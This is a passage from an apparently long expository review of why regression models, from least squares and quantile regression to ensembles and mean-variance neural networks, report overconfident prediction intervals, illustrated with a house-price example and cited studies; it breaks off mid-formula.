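The factor $1/(1-p/n)$ also appears in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), which studies the limit where $n$ and $p$ grow in a fixed ratio.

The training error is too small by the factor $1-p/n$ and the new error is too large by the same factor. The reported standard deviation is therefore $1-p/n$ times the true one: 90% of it with 100 parameters, 50% with 500 and 10% with 900. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 reported standard deviations either way, and its coverage follows from the bell curve:

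| Parameters | Typical training error (euros) | Typical error on new houses (euros) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage after dividing by $n-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19,000 | 21,000 | 92% | 94% |
| 500 | 14,000 | 28,000 | 67% | 83% |
| 900 | 6,000 | 63,000 | 16% | 46% |

With 1,000 parameters the model interpolates, and the intervals have zero width.

*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar simulation with 100 training examples and between 5 and 200 inputs. Each interval was the prediction plus or minus the 90th percentile of the absolute training errors, a method that doesn't assume the errors follow a bell curve. Coverage fell far below 90% as the number of inputs grew, and it was exactly zero from 100 inputs on. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) likewise warns that intervals built from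 ordinary training errors are generally invalid when a model has many parameters.

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) shows that, in least squares, double descent can lower the test error again beyond the interpolation point. The training error stays at zero, though, so coverage also stays at zero even as the predictions improve. In this setting, overconfidence therefore grows with model size only until the model interpolates.

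### The classical correction and what it leaves out

Statisticians have long known that training errors understate the noise. The textbook correction is to divide the sum of squared training errors by $n-p$ instead of $n$. This exactly offsets the factor $1-p/n$, so the estimate equals the true noise variance on average. With 500 parameters, the correction raises the estimated noise level from 14,000 euros to 20,000. *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) points out that the correction breaks down once the model interpolates, because all the training errors are then zero.

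The last column of the table gives the coverage with this correction. It removes most of the small shortfall at 100 parameters, but at 900 the intervals still cover only 46% of new sales. The noise level is now right, so the remaining shortfall must come from errors in the weights. *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables* (Steinberger and Leeb, 2016) shows why more data doesn't remove these errors if the number of parameters grows in proportion. The mean squared error of the fitted function, divided by the noise variance, then typically settles at a positive constant. In the house example this constant is about 0.11 with 100 parameters, 1 with 500 and 9 with 900, so with 500 parameters the errors in the fitted prices are about as large as the noise.

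A larger correction is still not enough. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) starts from a classical result about new targets at the training inputs, such as second sales of the same 1,000 houses. For least squares, the expected squared error on those second sales exceeds the training error by $2\sigma^2p/n$. Adding this to the training error gives $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$, which allows for some of the error in the weights. Coverage would then be about 95%, 91% and 61% for the three models.

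The remaining gap arises because new houses differ from the training houses. With 900 parameters, the expected squared error is 1.9 times the noise variance on second sales of the training houses but about 10 times on new houses. The weights can be badly wrong for combinations of features that are rare in the training data, and these mistakes add little to the error on second sales.

Even in this simple case, overconfidence has two sources. Fitting the noise makes the reported spread too small, and inaccuracy in the fitted function makes errors on new data larger than the noise. Explanations based on overfitting usually include only the first source, but both grow with $p/n$ up to interpolation, so the prediction that larger models are more overconfident holds in that range whether or not the second is included.

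### Why the number of parameters can mislead

A model doesn't need many parameters to overfit. A method that predicts a house's price as the average price of the five most similar houses in the training data has no weights to fit. But when it predicts the price of a training house, that house is one of the five, so its own price makes up a fifth of the prediction.

Suppose the five houses have the same expected price. The mean squared training error is then $0.8\sigma^2$, while the expected squared error on a new house is $1.2\sigma^2$. As a result, 95% intervals based on the training errors cover only about 89% of new sales. If the method uses only the nearest house, it fits the training prices exactly, so the intervals have zero width.

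What matters is how strongly each target pulls on its own prediction. The usual measure of this is the *degrees of freedom*, which Patil and colleagues define as

$$\mathrm{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $\hat f(x_i)$ is the fitted value for example $i$ and the training inputs are held fixed. For least squares this equals $p$, and for the five-house average it is $n/5$. The gap between the training error and the error on second sales is $2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}/n$ for any model, whether it is a straight line or a deep network.

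A model that interpolates its training data has $n$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of training points, however many parameters it has. But a large network may have few degrees of freedom if its training limits how closely it follows individual targets. Overfitting is therefore a more plausible explanation for overconfidence when it means fitting the training targets closely than when it means having many weights.

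Barber and colleagues prove a matching result for intervals based on training errors. Once slightly widened, these intervals have nearly the right coverage if removing any one training example hardly changes the prediction, both at that example and at a new one. The five-house average fails this condition at the training houses but meets it at new houses, because a randomly chosen training house is rarely among the five nearest to a new one.

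### Evidence from deep networks

The medical imaging study provides some of the clearest evidence that this happens in deep networks. It tested three network architectures on each of four tasks, including estimating a child's age from an image of the hand. After training, the researchers multiplied each network's reported standard deviations by a single factor, chosen to fit a separate set of validation images. Unlike most calibration scores, this factor shows the direction of the error, because a value above 1 means the reported uncertainty was too small. The factor was above 1 for all twelve combinations of task and architecture, ranging from 1.26 to 3.98, even though the reported uncertainty already included an allowance for model uncertainty.

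For one network on the age task, the nominal 90% intervals contained only about 50% of the true ages. Normally distributed errors would produce this result if they were about 2.4 times as large as reported, close to the factor of 2.54 the researchers found for that network.

The study also found that, as training went on, the network's error on the training images fell below its error on the test images, and the reported variance became too small. Stopping at around the 50th pass through the data would have given about the right variance, but the test error was still falling then, so the network was overconfident when its predictions were best.

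*The Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation Using a Separate Formulation with Virtual Residuals* (2020) found the same problem in a network that estimates people's ages. Training ended before the validation error started to rise, which is the usual precaution against overfitting. Even so, most of the training errors were below 1, and the test errors were clearly larger. Stopping at that point protects the accuracy of the predictions, but it can be too late to keep the reported uncertainty reliable.

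Barber and colleagues also tested small neural networks on three real datasets, which covered crime rates, comments on blog posts and use of medical services. They drew 200 training examples from each and built intervals from the training errors. The intervals fell short of 90% coverage in some settings but not all.

These studies support the mechanism, but none varied network size while holding everything else fixed. The medical imaging study lists network capacity among the factors left for future work. A scaling factor above 1 would also be expected if the networks had estimated the noise correctly but predicted inaccurate means.

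### The experiment on layer size

Hamilton and colleagues did vary the network's size, in an appendix to a paper mainly about training networks with a full likelihood, including its scale, instead of a fixed loss such as the squared error. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on a synthetic regression dataset. The hidden units were *ReLUs*, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The calibration error, as defined by Kuleshov and colleagues, rose with the size of the layer.

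They explain the overconfidence as "a symptom of over-fitting" and therefore conjecture that it will occur with any likelihood. They compare the result to the finding of Guo and colleagues (2017) that larger classifiers are more overconfident. They add that the effect also appears on the paper's other datasets and with other architectures, but they show no plots for these.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The plotted score doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the appendix doesn't report coverage, interval width, or the training and test errors at each layer size, any of which would help show whether the larger networks were overconfident. The appendix also doesn't specify whether the networks in the plot learned their scale or had a fixed one, and the conjecture depends on that.

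### Would any likelihood show it?

Many likelihoods have a scale $s$ that stretches or narrows the distribution without changing its shape. If training fits the scale to the training errors, halving all of these errors halves the best scale. This holds for the Gaussian, whose best scale is the root mean squared training error, and for the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, whose best scale is the mean absolute training error, as well as for heavier-tailed distributions. For all of these, overfitting narrows the intervals, as conjectured, and switching from one distribution to another does not prevent this.

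A fixed scale, however, can't become narrower. Hamilton and colleagues note that the ordinary squared error corresponds to a Gaussian with a standard deviation fixed at 1, and they rescale the targets in every regression dataset to a variance of 1. A network with this fixed scale therefore always predicts a standard deviation equal to that of the targets. If house prices in a city had a standard deviation of 100,000 euros, the network's 90% interval would extend 164,500 euros either side of every prediction.

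Such a network is underconfident as soon as it predicts better than always guessing the average price. Suppose that widening a layer reduces the typical error on new houses from 80,000 euros to 50,000 and then to 20,000. The calibration error, which is the sum of squared gaps at the five levels used earlier, rises from 0.008 to 0.065 and then to 0.195. It increases with layer size, as in the plot, only because the predictions have improved. If a still wider layer overfitted and its errors on new houses grew again, the calibration error would fall. The network would become overconfident only once its typical error exceeded 100,000 euros, the typical error of always guessing the average price.

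A fixed scale can still produce overconfidence if it is set near the noise level. In the least-squares example, fixing it at the true noise level of 20,000 euros gives coverage of 94%, 83% and 46% (last column of the table). The intervals stay the same width as the model grows, but the errors get larger, so more of them fall outside the intervals.

Some distributions fall in between. The Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts, has a variance equal to its mean, so the network cannot shrink the variance without also lowering the mean. A network that reproduces every training count exactly still reports roughly the right noise variance. It is overconfident, but a second count at the same input would fall inside its nominal 95% interval about 83% of the time when the counts are large.

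The conjecture therefore holds for likelihoods that learn their scale from the training errors, and not for likelihoods in general.

### Linear models compared with small networks

Tables elsewhere in the same paper allow a rough check of whether greater capacity goes with worse calibration. They list the calibration error on test data for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer, on the eight datasets that the paper uses for regression. Each model appears in a base version and in a version that predicts a separate scale for each input:

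| Dataset | Linear, base | Network, base | Linear, predicted scale | Network, predicted scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.097 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.146 |
| Kinematics | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Bank | 0.273 | 0.417 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Wine | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| MPG | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| CPU | 0.359 | 0.554 | 0.129 | 0.021 |
| Soil | 0.122 | 0.602 | 0.023 | 0.307 |
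| Fried | 0.077 | 0.472 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

In the base versions, the network is worse calibrated than the linear model on seven of the eight datasets. This is weak support for the overfitting account, because the networks have only ten hidden neurons. With ten inputs, that makes 121 weights, too few to fit much noise unless the dataset is very small.

A fixed scale of 1 would explain the pattern better. The networks probably predict more accurately than the linear models, so with a fixed scale their intervals would be too wide by a larger margin. The paper never defines its base version, but a fixed scale of 1 fits the definition of the squared error and the rescaled targets. The paper also starts learned scales at 1 by default, to match the squared error.

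The reported NLLs are inconsistent with a fixed standard deviation of 1. The Gaussian NLL can't be negative with that standard deviation, but the base network has −0.102 on CPU and −0.131 on Soil. The base linear model's NLL of 7.7 on Wine would require typical errors almost four times the spread of the targets. The column labelled mean squared error may be a second calibration measure with the wrong label, because for the base models it ranks the eight datasets in exactly the same order as the calibration error.

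The versions that predict their scale are more informative, whatever the base version was, because they learn the scale from errors on the same training data. If the base networks were badly calibrated because overfitting had shrunk those errors, the learned scale should be too small as well. But the network's calibration error falls from 0.472 to 0.000 on Fried and from 0.417 to 0.001 on Bank, so the base versions on these datasets most likely had an unsuitable scale rather than an overfitted one. With predicted scales, the network is worse calibrated than the linear model on only three of the eight datasets.

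One of those three, Crime, does look like overfitting. The calibration error doesn't show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident there, but the test NLL shows that it is overconfident. With a predicted scale, the network's NLL is 478, compared with 17 for the linear model. Making every interval a million times too wide would add only about 14 to the NLL, so at least some errors must have been far larger than the network predicted. If all test examples contributed equally, the typical error would be about 31 predicted standard deviations, though a few extreme cases could also produce this average.

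Barber and colleagues used the same crime data, which cover 1,994 communities and have 99 inputs after cleaning. A ten-neuron network on these inputs has 1,011 weights for the predicted mean alone, about one for every two communities. At a similar ratio, the least-squares intervals covered only 67% of new sales.

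## The view that estimation error is the cause, even in small models

In the least-squares example, the 95% intervals of a model with 500 parameters and a correct noise estimate covered only 83% of new sales, because its fitted prices were wrong. The estimation-error view attributes overconfidence to mistakes of this kind. Bai and colleagues proved that, in quantile regression, the learned quantiles still cover too few new targets when the model has exactly the right form and there are many more examples than parameters.

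### The size of the shortfall

Their data follow the linear model

$$y=w_\star^{\top}x+z,$$

where $x$ holds the $d$ features of an example, $w_\star$ the true coefficients and $z$ the noise, which does not depend on the features. The true quantile at level $\alpha$ is $w_\star^{\top}x+z_\alpha$, where $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$ quantile of the noise. In a city that fits this model, the 90% quantile lies the same number of euros above the expected price for every house. Quantile regression estimates the coefficients and the constant $z_\alpha$, called the *intercept*, by minimising the pinball loss on $n$ examples. The fitted function has the same form as the true one, so it can go wrong only because the sample is finite.

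For levels between 50% and 100%, and a small ratio $d/n$, the coverage of the fitted quantile approaches

$$\alpha-\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)\frac{d}{n}$$

as $n$ and $d$ grow together. With ten examples per parameter, a 90% quantile therefore covers about 86% of new targets.

The formula does not depend on the shape of the noise. The theorem requires only that the noise have a smooth density that is positive at the quantile, so it can be skewed. The theorem also assumes normally distributed features, which Bai and colleagues describe as a technical convenience. The requirement that $d/n$ be small is a more serious restriction, and the theorem gives no threshold for it.

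Too many new targets also fall below the fitted lower quantiles, so an interval loses coverage at both ends. With ten examples per parameter, about 10% of new targets fall below the fitted 5% quantile and about 10% fall above the fitted 95% quantile, so the nominal 90% interval contains only about 80% of them.

Classical statistics doesn't reveal this effect because it holds the number of parameters fixed as the sample grows, and coverage is correct in that limit. With one feature and 1,000 examples, coverage at the 90% level falls short by only 0.04 percentage points. Other theoretical results bound the size of the gap but don't show whether coverage is too high or too low.

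### Why errors in both directions do not cancel

An error in the coefficients makes the fitted quantile too high for some houses and too low for others. These mistakes may not cancel in the overall coverage.

Suppose that the noise in house prices is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, so that the true 90% quantile lies 25,600 euros above the expected price. If the fitted quantile for one house is 10,000 euros too high, the chance that the sale price falls below it rises from 90% to 96.3%. If the fitted quantile for another house is 10,000 euros too low, the chance falls to 78.3%. The drop is almost twice as large as the rise, so the average chance for the two houses is 87.3%, which is below the intended 90%.

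The bell curve thins out away from its centre, so fewer sale prices lie in the 10,000 euros just above the 90% quantile than in the 10,000 euros just below it. Raising the quantile by 10,000 euros therefore adds less coverage than lowering it by the same amount removes. At the median the curve is symmetric, so the gains and losses cancel. The net loss of coverage grows with the square of the error, so halving the error reduces the loss to about a quarter.

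The error in the example is realistic in size. With normal noise and ten examples per parameter, the fitted 90% quantile is typically off by about 11,000 euros. The least-squares estimate of the expected price from the same data is off by only about 6,700 euros, partly because it uses all the prices, while a high quantile depends mostly on the few prices near it.

Bai and colleagues also prove a version of this result that does not depend on how the coefficients were estimated. If the intercept is known exactly and the level is above 75%, any sufficiently small error in the coefficients lowers coverage by at least an amount proportional to the square of the error. The noise can vary between inputs, as long as the true quantile is linear, the noise has a symmetric density with a single peak, and the features and noise level satisfy symmetry conditions.

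The intercept has an estimation error too, and its direction depends on the noise. For normal noise the fitted intercept is too low, which reduces coverage further. With ten examples per parameter, error in the coefficients lowers coverage by about 3.3 percentage points at the 90% level, and error in the intercept lowers it by another 0.7. If the noise density drops steeply at the quantile, the fitted intercept is too high, which offsets part of the loss from the coefficients. Under the theorem's assumptions it never offsets all of that loss, because for small $d/n$ the two effects always add up to a total loss of $(\alpha-\tfrac12)d/n$.

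### When the model interpolates

A model that interpolates its training data has zero pinball loss at every quantile level, so training for the 90% quantile gives the same function as training for the 10% quantile, and the interval between them has zero width.

Bai and colleagues prove that gradient descent started from zero converges to the interpolating function with the smallest coefficients. If the noise is symmetric and the model has sufficiently more parameters than examples, its coverage is close to 50% whatever level the user asked for. A new price is then about as likely to fall above the prediction as below it. More data does not help if the number of parameters grows with it.

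### Simulations and the pseudo-label test

Because the theorem concerns infinitely large datasets and may not describe real ones, Bai and colleagues simulated the linear model with 100 features and between 200 and 5,000 examples, using eight random datasets for each setting. They calculated each model's coverage exactly from its coefficients, which avoided the random variation of a test set. Coverage was consistently below the target level, and the results agreed closely with the full theoretical solution. The simple formula was accurate for almost all ratios up to $d/n=0.5$ at the 80% level, but only for small ratios at the 90% and 95% levels.

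Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, found the same pattern with 300 examples and a 90% quantile. With one feature, about 10% of new targets fell above the estimated quantile, as intended. The share was visibly too high with 15 and 30 features, and more than 20% with 90 features, where the formula gives 22%.

On real data, a linear quantile model might also under-cover simply because the true quantile is not linear. Bai and colleagues tested this on a medical expenditure survey with 139 features. They fitted a linear model to the real targets, then replaced each target with the model's prediction plus normal noise, using a noise level estimated on held-out data. The true quantiles of these *pseudo-labels* are linear, so any under-coverage on them must have another cause. Bai and colleagues then trained a 90% quantile model on each kind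 of target, varying $d/n$ by discarding examples.

With 100 examples per feature, coverage was 89.8% on the real targets and 90.1% on the pseudo-labels. With five examples per feature, it was 87.2% and 87.0%. Real targets and pseudo-labels therefore differed by at most 0.3 points, much less than the standard deviation between runs (0.7 to 1.5 points). Under-coverage was no worse on real data than on data from a linear model, although this was a single dataset.

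The formula predicts about 82% coverage with five examples per feature, but even on the pseudo-labels, the actual shortfall was less than half the predicted one. Survey features often overlap, so 139 of them may act like fewer, and training may have stopped before the loss reached its minimum. In either case, the model would fit less noise than the theory assumes. The theory seems to be right that the model under-covers on real data, but to overstate by how much. On the same survey, the neural networks that Bai and colleagues trained under-covered more than the linear model.

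### The leave-one-out correction

If the shortfall in coverage is predictable, one remedy is to train for a higher quantile than needed. With twenty examples per parameter, training for the 92% quantile gives about 90% coverage. But the formula behind this correction predicted too large a shortfall on the survey data, so Gibbs and colleagues estimate the shortfall from the data instead.

They use *leave-one-out* coverage. They remove one house from the training data, fit the quantile to the rest, and check whether the removed house sold for less than its predicted quantile. Repeating this for every house gives a fair estimate of coverage, because each house is tested against a fit that didn't use it. Done directly, this takes 1,000 fits for 1,000 houses at every setting under consideration.

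Gibbs and colleagues found a way to get all the leave-one-out results from one fit. Solving a quantile regression also produces a *dual variable* for each training example, which is the rate at which the minimum total loss changes as that example's target rises. For a 90% quantile, the dual variable is 0.9 if the price lies above the fitted quantile, −0.1 if it lies below, and somewhere in between if it lies exactly on the quantile. They prove that, under mild conditions, the dual variable is positive exactly when the price would lie above a quantile fitted without that house.

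These variables also explain the 86% coverage. With 1,000 houses and 100 features, the fitted 90% quantile passes exactly through about 100 of the training prices. When $d/n$ is small, the dual variables of these houses are spread roughly evenly between −0.1 and 0.9. Because of the intercept, all the dual variables must add up to zero, which implies that about 50 prices lie above the quantile and 850 below it. The quantile therefore covers about 95% of the training prices. But around 90 of the 100 prices on the quantile have positive dual variables and would lie above it if they were left out of the fit. Adding the 50 already above gives 140 misses, or 86% coverage.

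By the same count, raising the level can't bring coverage above about 90%. Even at a level close to 100%, when no training price lies above the fitted quantile, the quantile still passes through about 100 of them, and each of these would lie above it if left out. This agrees with simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, in which adjusting the level restored 90% coverage only up to $d/n=0.1$. Adding a constant to the quantile and refitting the coefficients also failed in their simulations, from about $d/n=0.3$.

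They therefore combine either adjustment with a penalty on large coefficients, which limits how closely the fit can follow individual prices. Among the combinations with the right leave-one-out coverage, they choose the one whose misses are least correlated with any feature. A penalty alone can also restore coverage, but only if it is strong enough to make the coefficients less accurate. A third method, which uses no penalty, adds the new house to the training data with a guessed price and raises the guess until the house's dual variable crosses a threshold set by the training houses. This requires much more calculation for every prediction.

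Leave-one-out coverage is guaranteed to converge to the true coverage as $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio below $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. The guarantee assumes a linear model with normal features, but it allows a penalty and a much wider range of ratios than the theorem of Bai and colleagues. It does not ensure exact coverage on any finite dataset.

The tests on real data used crime rates, with up to 99 features and 400 training examples, and the number of times readers shared news articles, with up to 55 features and 200 training examples. Over 20 random splits, all three methods gave 90% intervals with about the right coverage, while the coverage of ordinary quantile regression fell further below 90% as the number of features rose. Among the methods with accurate coverage, the two with a penalty gave the narrowest intervals. An earlier randomised method by the same researchers gave intervals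 up to twice as wide as those from the level adjustment. However, the misses of the two methods with a penalty were more strongly related to the features than those of the third.

These results do not transfer directly to deep networks, because the proofs require predictions that are linear in the parameters and a loss with no false minima, and deep networks have neither.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

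Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, give the same explanation for more flexible models. In their simulations, intervals built from estimates of the mean and variance under-covered even with normal data and a large sample. They attribute this to variation in the estimates, which the intervals leave out. Ensembles and Bayesian methods are meant to include it.

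A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the network's weights, the *prior*, and uses the training data to update it to a *posterior*. It then averages the predictions over the posterior, so the intervals widen wherever plausible weights give different predictions. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that intervals from a posterior usually have guaranteed coverage only in the limit of unlimited data. The exact posterior is impractical to calculate for large networks, so researchers approximate it. One approximation, *dropout*, switches off random units and records how much the prediction changes.

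*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes ensembles as the de facto gold standard in the field, but adds that their advantage shrinks once the individual members are calibrated. Whether an ensemble corrects the shortfall depends on whether its members make different errors. In the earlier example, the noise had a standard deviation of 20,000 euros and the predicted means were off by 24,000. If five such networks make independent errors, most of the error averages out, but the differences between their predictions still add to the reported spread, so the 90% intervals cover about 97% of new sales. If all five make the same error, their predictions are identical and the intervals cover 71%, the same as for a single network.

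Ensemble members trained on the same noisy targets tend to make the same mistakes. Linear quantile regression is the extreme case. When the best fit is unique, every member reaches it from any starting point, so ensembling leaves the interval unchanged and the estimation error remains.

The *bootstrap* trains each copy on slightly different data, but it does not reliably solve this problem. The pairs bootstrap draws a new dataset from the original examples, with repeats. The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs and creates new targets by adding randomly drawn training errors to the fitted values. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) studies how well these methods capture the uncertainty in a single coefficient of a linear regression. As the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, the pairs bootstrap gives intervals that are far too wide,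 and the residual bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

Both results make sense in the house example. A bootstrap sample of 1,000 houses contains only about 632 different ones, so a 500-parameter model fitted to it has far less data than the original model had, and its coefficients vary too much from sample to sample. The residual bootstrap adds noise the size of the training errors, which are smaller than the true noise.

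*Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to models with more parameters than examples. In these models, both bootstraps understate the variance, and the residual bootstrap fails completely when the model fits the training data exactly, because there are no training errors to add. A well-chosen penalty on the coefficients reduces the problem but does not remove it. These results concern linear models, but they give reason not to assume that retraining on resampled data measures the right amount of uncertainty.

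Recent tests on neural networks found errors in both directions. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms and built intervals from their disagreement. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared an ensemble that used only its members' disagreement with one whose members also predicted the noise. *A recursive Bayesian neural network for constitutive modeling of sands* (2025) tested a Bayesian network on simulated soil tests.

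| Task | Method | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash simulation | Disagreement among ten networks | 95% | 42% on average |
| Biomass | Disagreement among five networks | 68% | 42% |
| Biomass | Five networks that also predict the noise | 68% | 71% |
| Biomass | Dropout | 68% | 24% |
| Soil tests | Single Bayesian networks | 95% | 90% (median) |
| Soil tests | Pooled Bayesian prediction | 95% | 99% |

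The crash ensemble predicted well, with an average error of 2.9%, but its coverage was very poor. In two of the five test runs, nine of its ten members agreed almost perfectly and were wrong in the same direction. Coverage was as low as 5% in one of these runs. It reached 65 to 67% in the other three, mostly because the tenth member had trained badly and widened the intervals. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, though five test runs are few.

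The biomass ensemble that also predicted the noise looks well calibrated, with 71% coverage, but its errors divided by the reported standard deviations had a spread of 1.76 instead of 1. The typical error was about the size reported, but the large errors were much larger, so intervals at higher confidence levels would probably have been too narrow. In the soil tests, coverage ranged from 68% to 100% across the individual networks, and pooling them made the intervals too wide.

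Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, ran a broader comparison on five regression datasets. They trained small networks on 30 to 500 examples, repeating each setting on 50 random subsets of the data. Nominal 90% intervals from a single mean-variance network contained almost none of the true values. The network's predicted variance collapsed during training, a problem well beyond ordinary estimation error. On the synthetic dataset, the single network also had a worse CRPS than the ensemble and dropout at every sample size.

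Neither dropout nor the ensemble was reliably better. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout had the better CRPS with 50 training examples, and the ensemble did with 200. Coverage was also hard to measure with so little training data. With 50 training examples, the coverage of one approximate Bayesian method had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across subsets. A single comparison on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence of whether a method's intervals are generally too wide or too narrow.

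### Whether this is overfitting by another name

Supporters of the overfitting account could reply that estimation error is a milder name for overfitting. Gibbs and colleagues themselves call the fault "overfitting bias". If overfitting means fitting the noise in the training data, the reply is correct for quantile regression. The fitted quantile in the house example passes exactly through about 100 noisy training prices, and the errors in the coefficients come from the same noise.

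But many people use "overfitting" to mean that a model is too complicated for its task, and in that sense the reply is wrong. The model that Bai and colleagues studied has the right form, and its problem is too few examples for the number of coefficients. Removing features would reduce the noise it fits, but it would also remove real information about prices and make the predictions worse if those features matter enough. A user who chooses a smaller model may get better coverage only by accepting wider intervals.

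Estimation error can also occur without overfitting, when the coefficients are wrong for reasons other than noise. By the version of the theorem with a known intercept, intervals that use coefficients estimated in another city would under-cover too, although those coefficients were never fitted to prices in this one. Overfitting also keeps the errors from showing up in the training data. If the user sets the intercept from prices that were not used to choose the coefficients, the errors show up in those prices and the interval can widen to allow for them.

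For networks that already predict well, the disagreement is substantive. Suppose a network's typical error on new houses is 10% larger than the noise. If it reports the noise correctly, its 90% intervals still cover about 87% of sales. For coverage to fall to 50%, as it did for one network in the medical imaging study, the typical error would have to be about 2.4 times the noise. If a network with close to the best possible predictions is that overconfident, estimation error can't be the only cause, and its reported noise must also be too small.

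## The view that learning the noise level from the training data is the cause

A mean-variance network can report too little noise because it learns the noise level from its errors on the training data. Training also fits the mean to that data, which shrinks the errors. According to the noise-level account, this double use of the data causes the overconfidence.

### What happens when an error reaches zero

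Training by gradient descent moves each output in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss. For one training example with error $r=y-\mu$ and reported variance $s=\sigma^2$, the slopes of the Gaussian NLL for the variance and the mean are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}=\frac{s-r^2}{2s^2},\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{s}.$$

As long as some error remains, the slope of the loss with respect to the variance $s$ is zero when $s$ equals the squared error $r^2$, so training raises a variance that is smaller than the squared error and lowers one that is larger. If the error is zero, the slope becomes $1/(2s)$, which is always positive, so training always lowers the variance, and the slope gets steeper as the variance shrinks. Jordahn and colleagues attribute variance collapse to this slope.

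Suppose that the network predicts the price of one training house exactly, and that the noise in house prices has a standard deviation of 20,000 euros. The table gives the loss for smaller and smaller reported standard deviations, in thousands of euros:

| Reported standard deviation | Training loss | Downward push on the variance | Expected loss on a second sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.00125 | 4.0 |
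| 10 | 2.30 | 0.005 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 50 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 5,000 | 4,000,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the standard deviation lowers the training loss by 2.30, so the loss has no lower bound. The last column shows the loss on a second sale of the same house, whose price typically differs from the first by about 28,000 euros because both prices contain noise. The loss on the second sale is lowest at a standard deviation of 28,000 euros, so each cut in the table makes the interval worse.

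Many networks don't output the variance directly. They pass a raw number through the *softplus* function, which turns any number into a positive one and behaves like an exponential when its input is very negative. In that range the gradient on the raw number is roughly constant, so the variance shrinks by about the same proportion at each training step. The collapse no longer accelerates, but the variance still shrinks without limit.

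The shrinking variance also affects the mean, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the mean is the error divided by the variance. An error of 1,000 euros therefore produces a gradient 400 times as large when the reported standard deviation is 1,000 euros as when it is 20,000. As the network fits some targets more closely, it reports a smaller variance for them, which makes training fit them more closely still.

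Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2024) that one exactly predicted target is enough to make the loss unbounded ("heteroskedastic" means that the noise varies between inputs). With 1,000 houses, a tenfold cut in the predicted noise at one house lowers the average loss by only 0.0023, but the cuts can go on forever. The variance output only has to be flexible enough to dip at that house without dipping at its neighbours. The mean needn't be flexible, since even a straight line can pass exactly through one point. If a network predicts the same variance for every house, its loss becomes unbounded only when it fits all the targets exactly.

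### What penalties can and cannot guarantee

Wong-Toi and colleagues used field theory, a method from statistical physics, to analyse networks flexible enough to represent any smooth function. This removes the details of the architecture from the problem. At a minimum of the loss, the slopes of the loss with respect to the predicted mean and the predicted variance must both be zero at every input. The slope for the mean is zero only if the error is zero, and the slope for the variance only if the variance equals the squared error. Together these conditions require a variance of zero, which no Gaussian distribution has, so the loss has no finite solution.

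The proof applies to a fixed set of training targets. If we instead average the loss over all the prices a house might fetch, the average squared error can't fall below the noise variance, and the loss has a finite minimum at the true mean and variance. Wong-Toi and colleagues make this distinction in an appendix to their 2025 extension of the paper. The NLL is therefore a sound measure, but it breaks down when a network can fit the particular prices it is trained on.

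A common remedy is to add a penalty on complicated functions to the loss. A 2025 paper proves that the loss still has no lower bound if the penalty covers only the mean or only the variance. In the proof, the mean passes through every target and the variance is the same tiny number everywhere. The theory penalises steepness, so a constant variance adds nothing to the penalty. Any penalty on the mean stays fixed as the variance shrinks, so shrinking the variance lowers the loss without limit.

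However, this construction still works with both penalties. The paper's proof that two penalties give a solution also assumes an upper limit on the *precision*, the inverse of the variance, and with that limit the loss couldn't fall forever even without penalties. The theory therefore shows that one penalty is not enough, but not that two are. Without the limit, any sensible solution that training finds is at best a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible.

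Their experiments penalised the networks' weights instead of steepness, which changes the conclusion. Their variance networks output the precision, and a very high precision requires large weights. The penalty grows with the square of the weights, while the loss falls only with the logarithm of the precision. Penalising every weight in the variance network, including the constant term in the last layer, is therefore enough to keep the loss bounded, whereas penalising only the mean network is not. The intervals can still be poor, because if the mean fits every target, the penalty rather than the data determines the reported noise.

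### Five regimes

To map the effect of the two penalties, Wong-Toi and colleagues write the loss as

$$\rho\cdot\text{NLL}+(1-\rho)\bigl[\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2+(1-\gamma)\lVert\phi\rVert^2\bigr],$$

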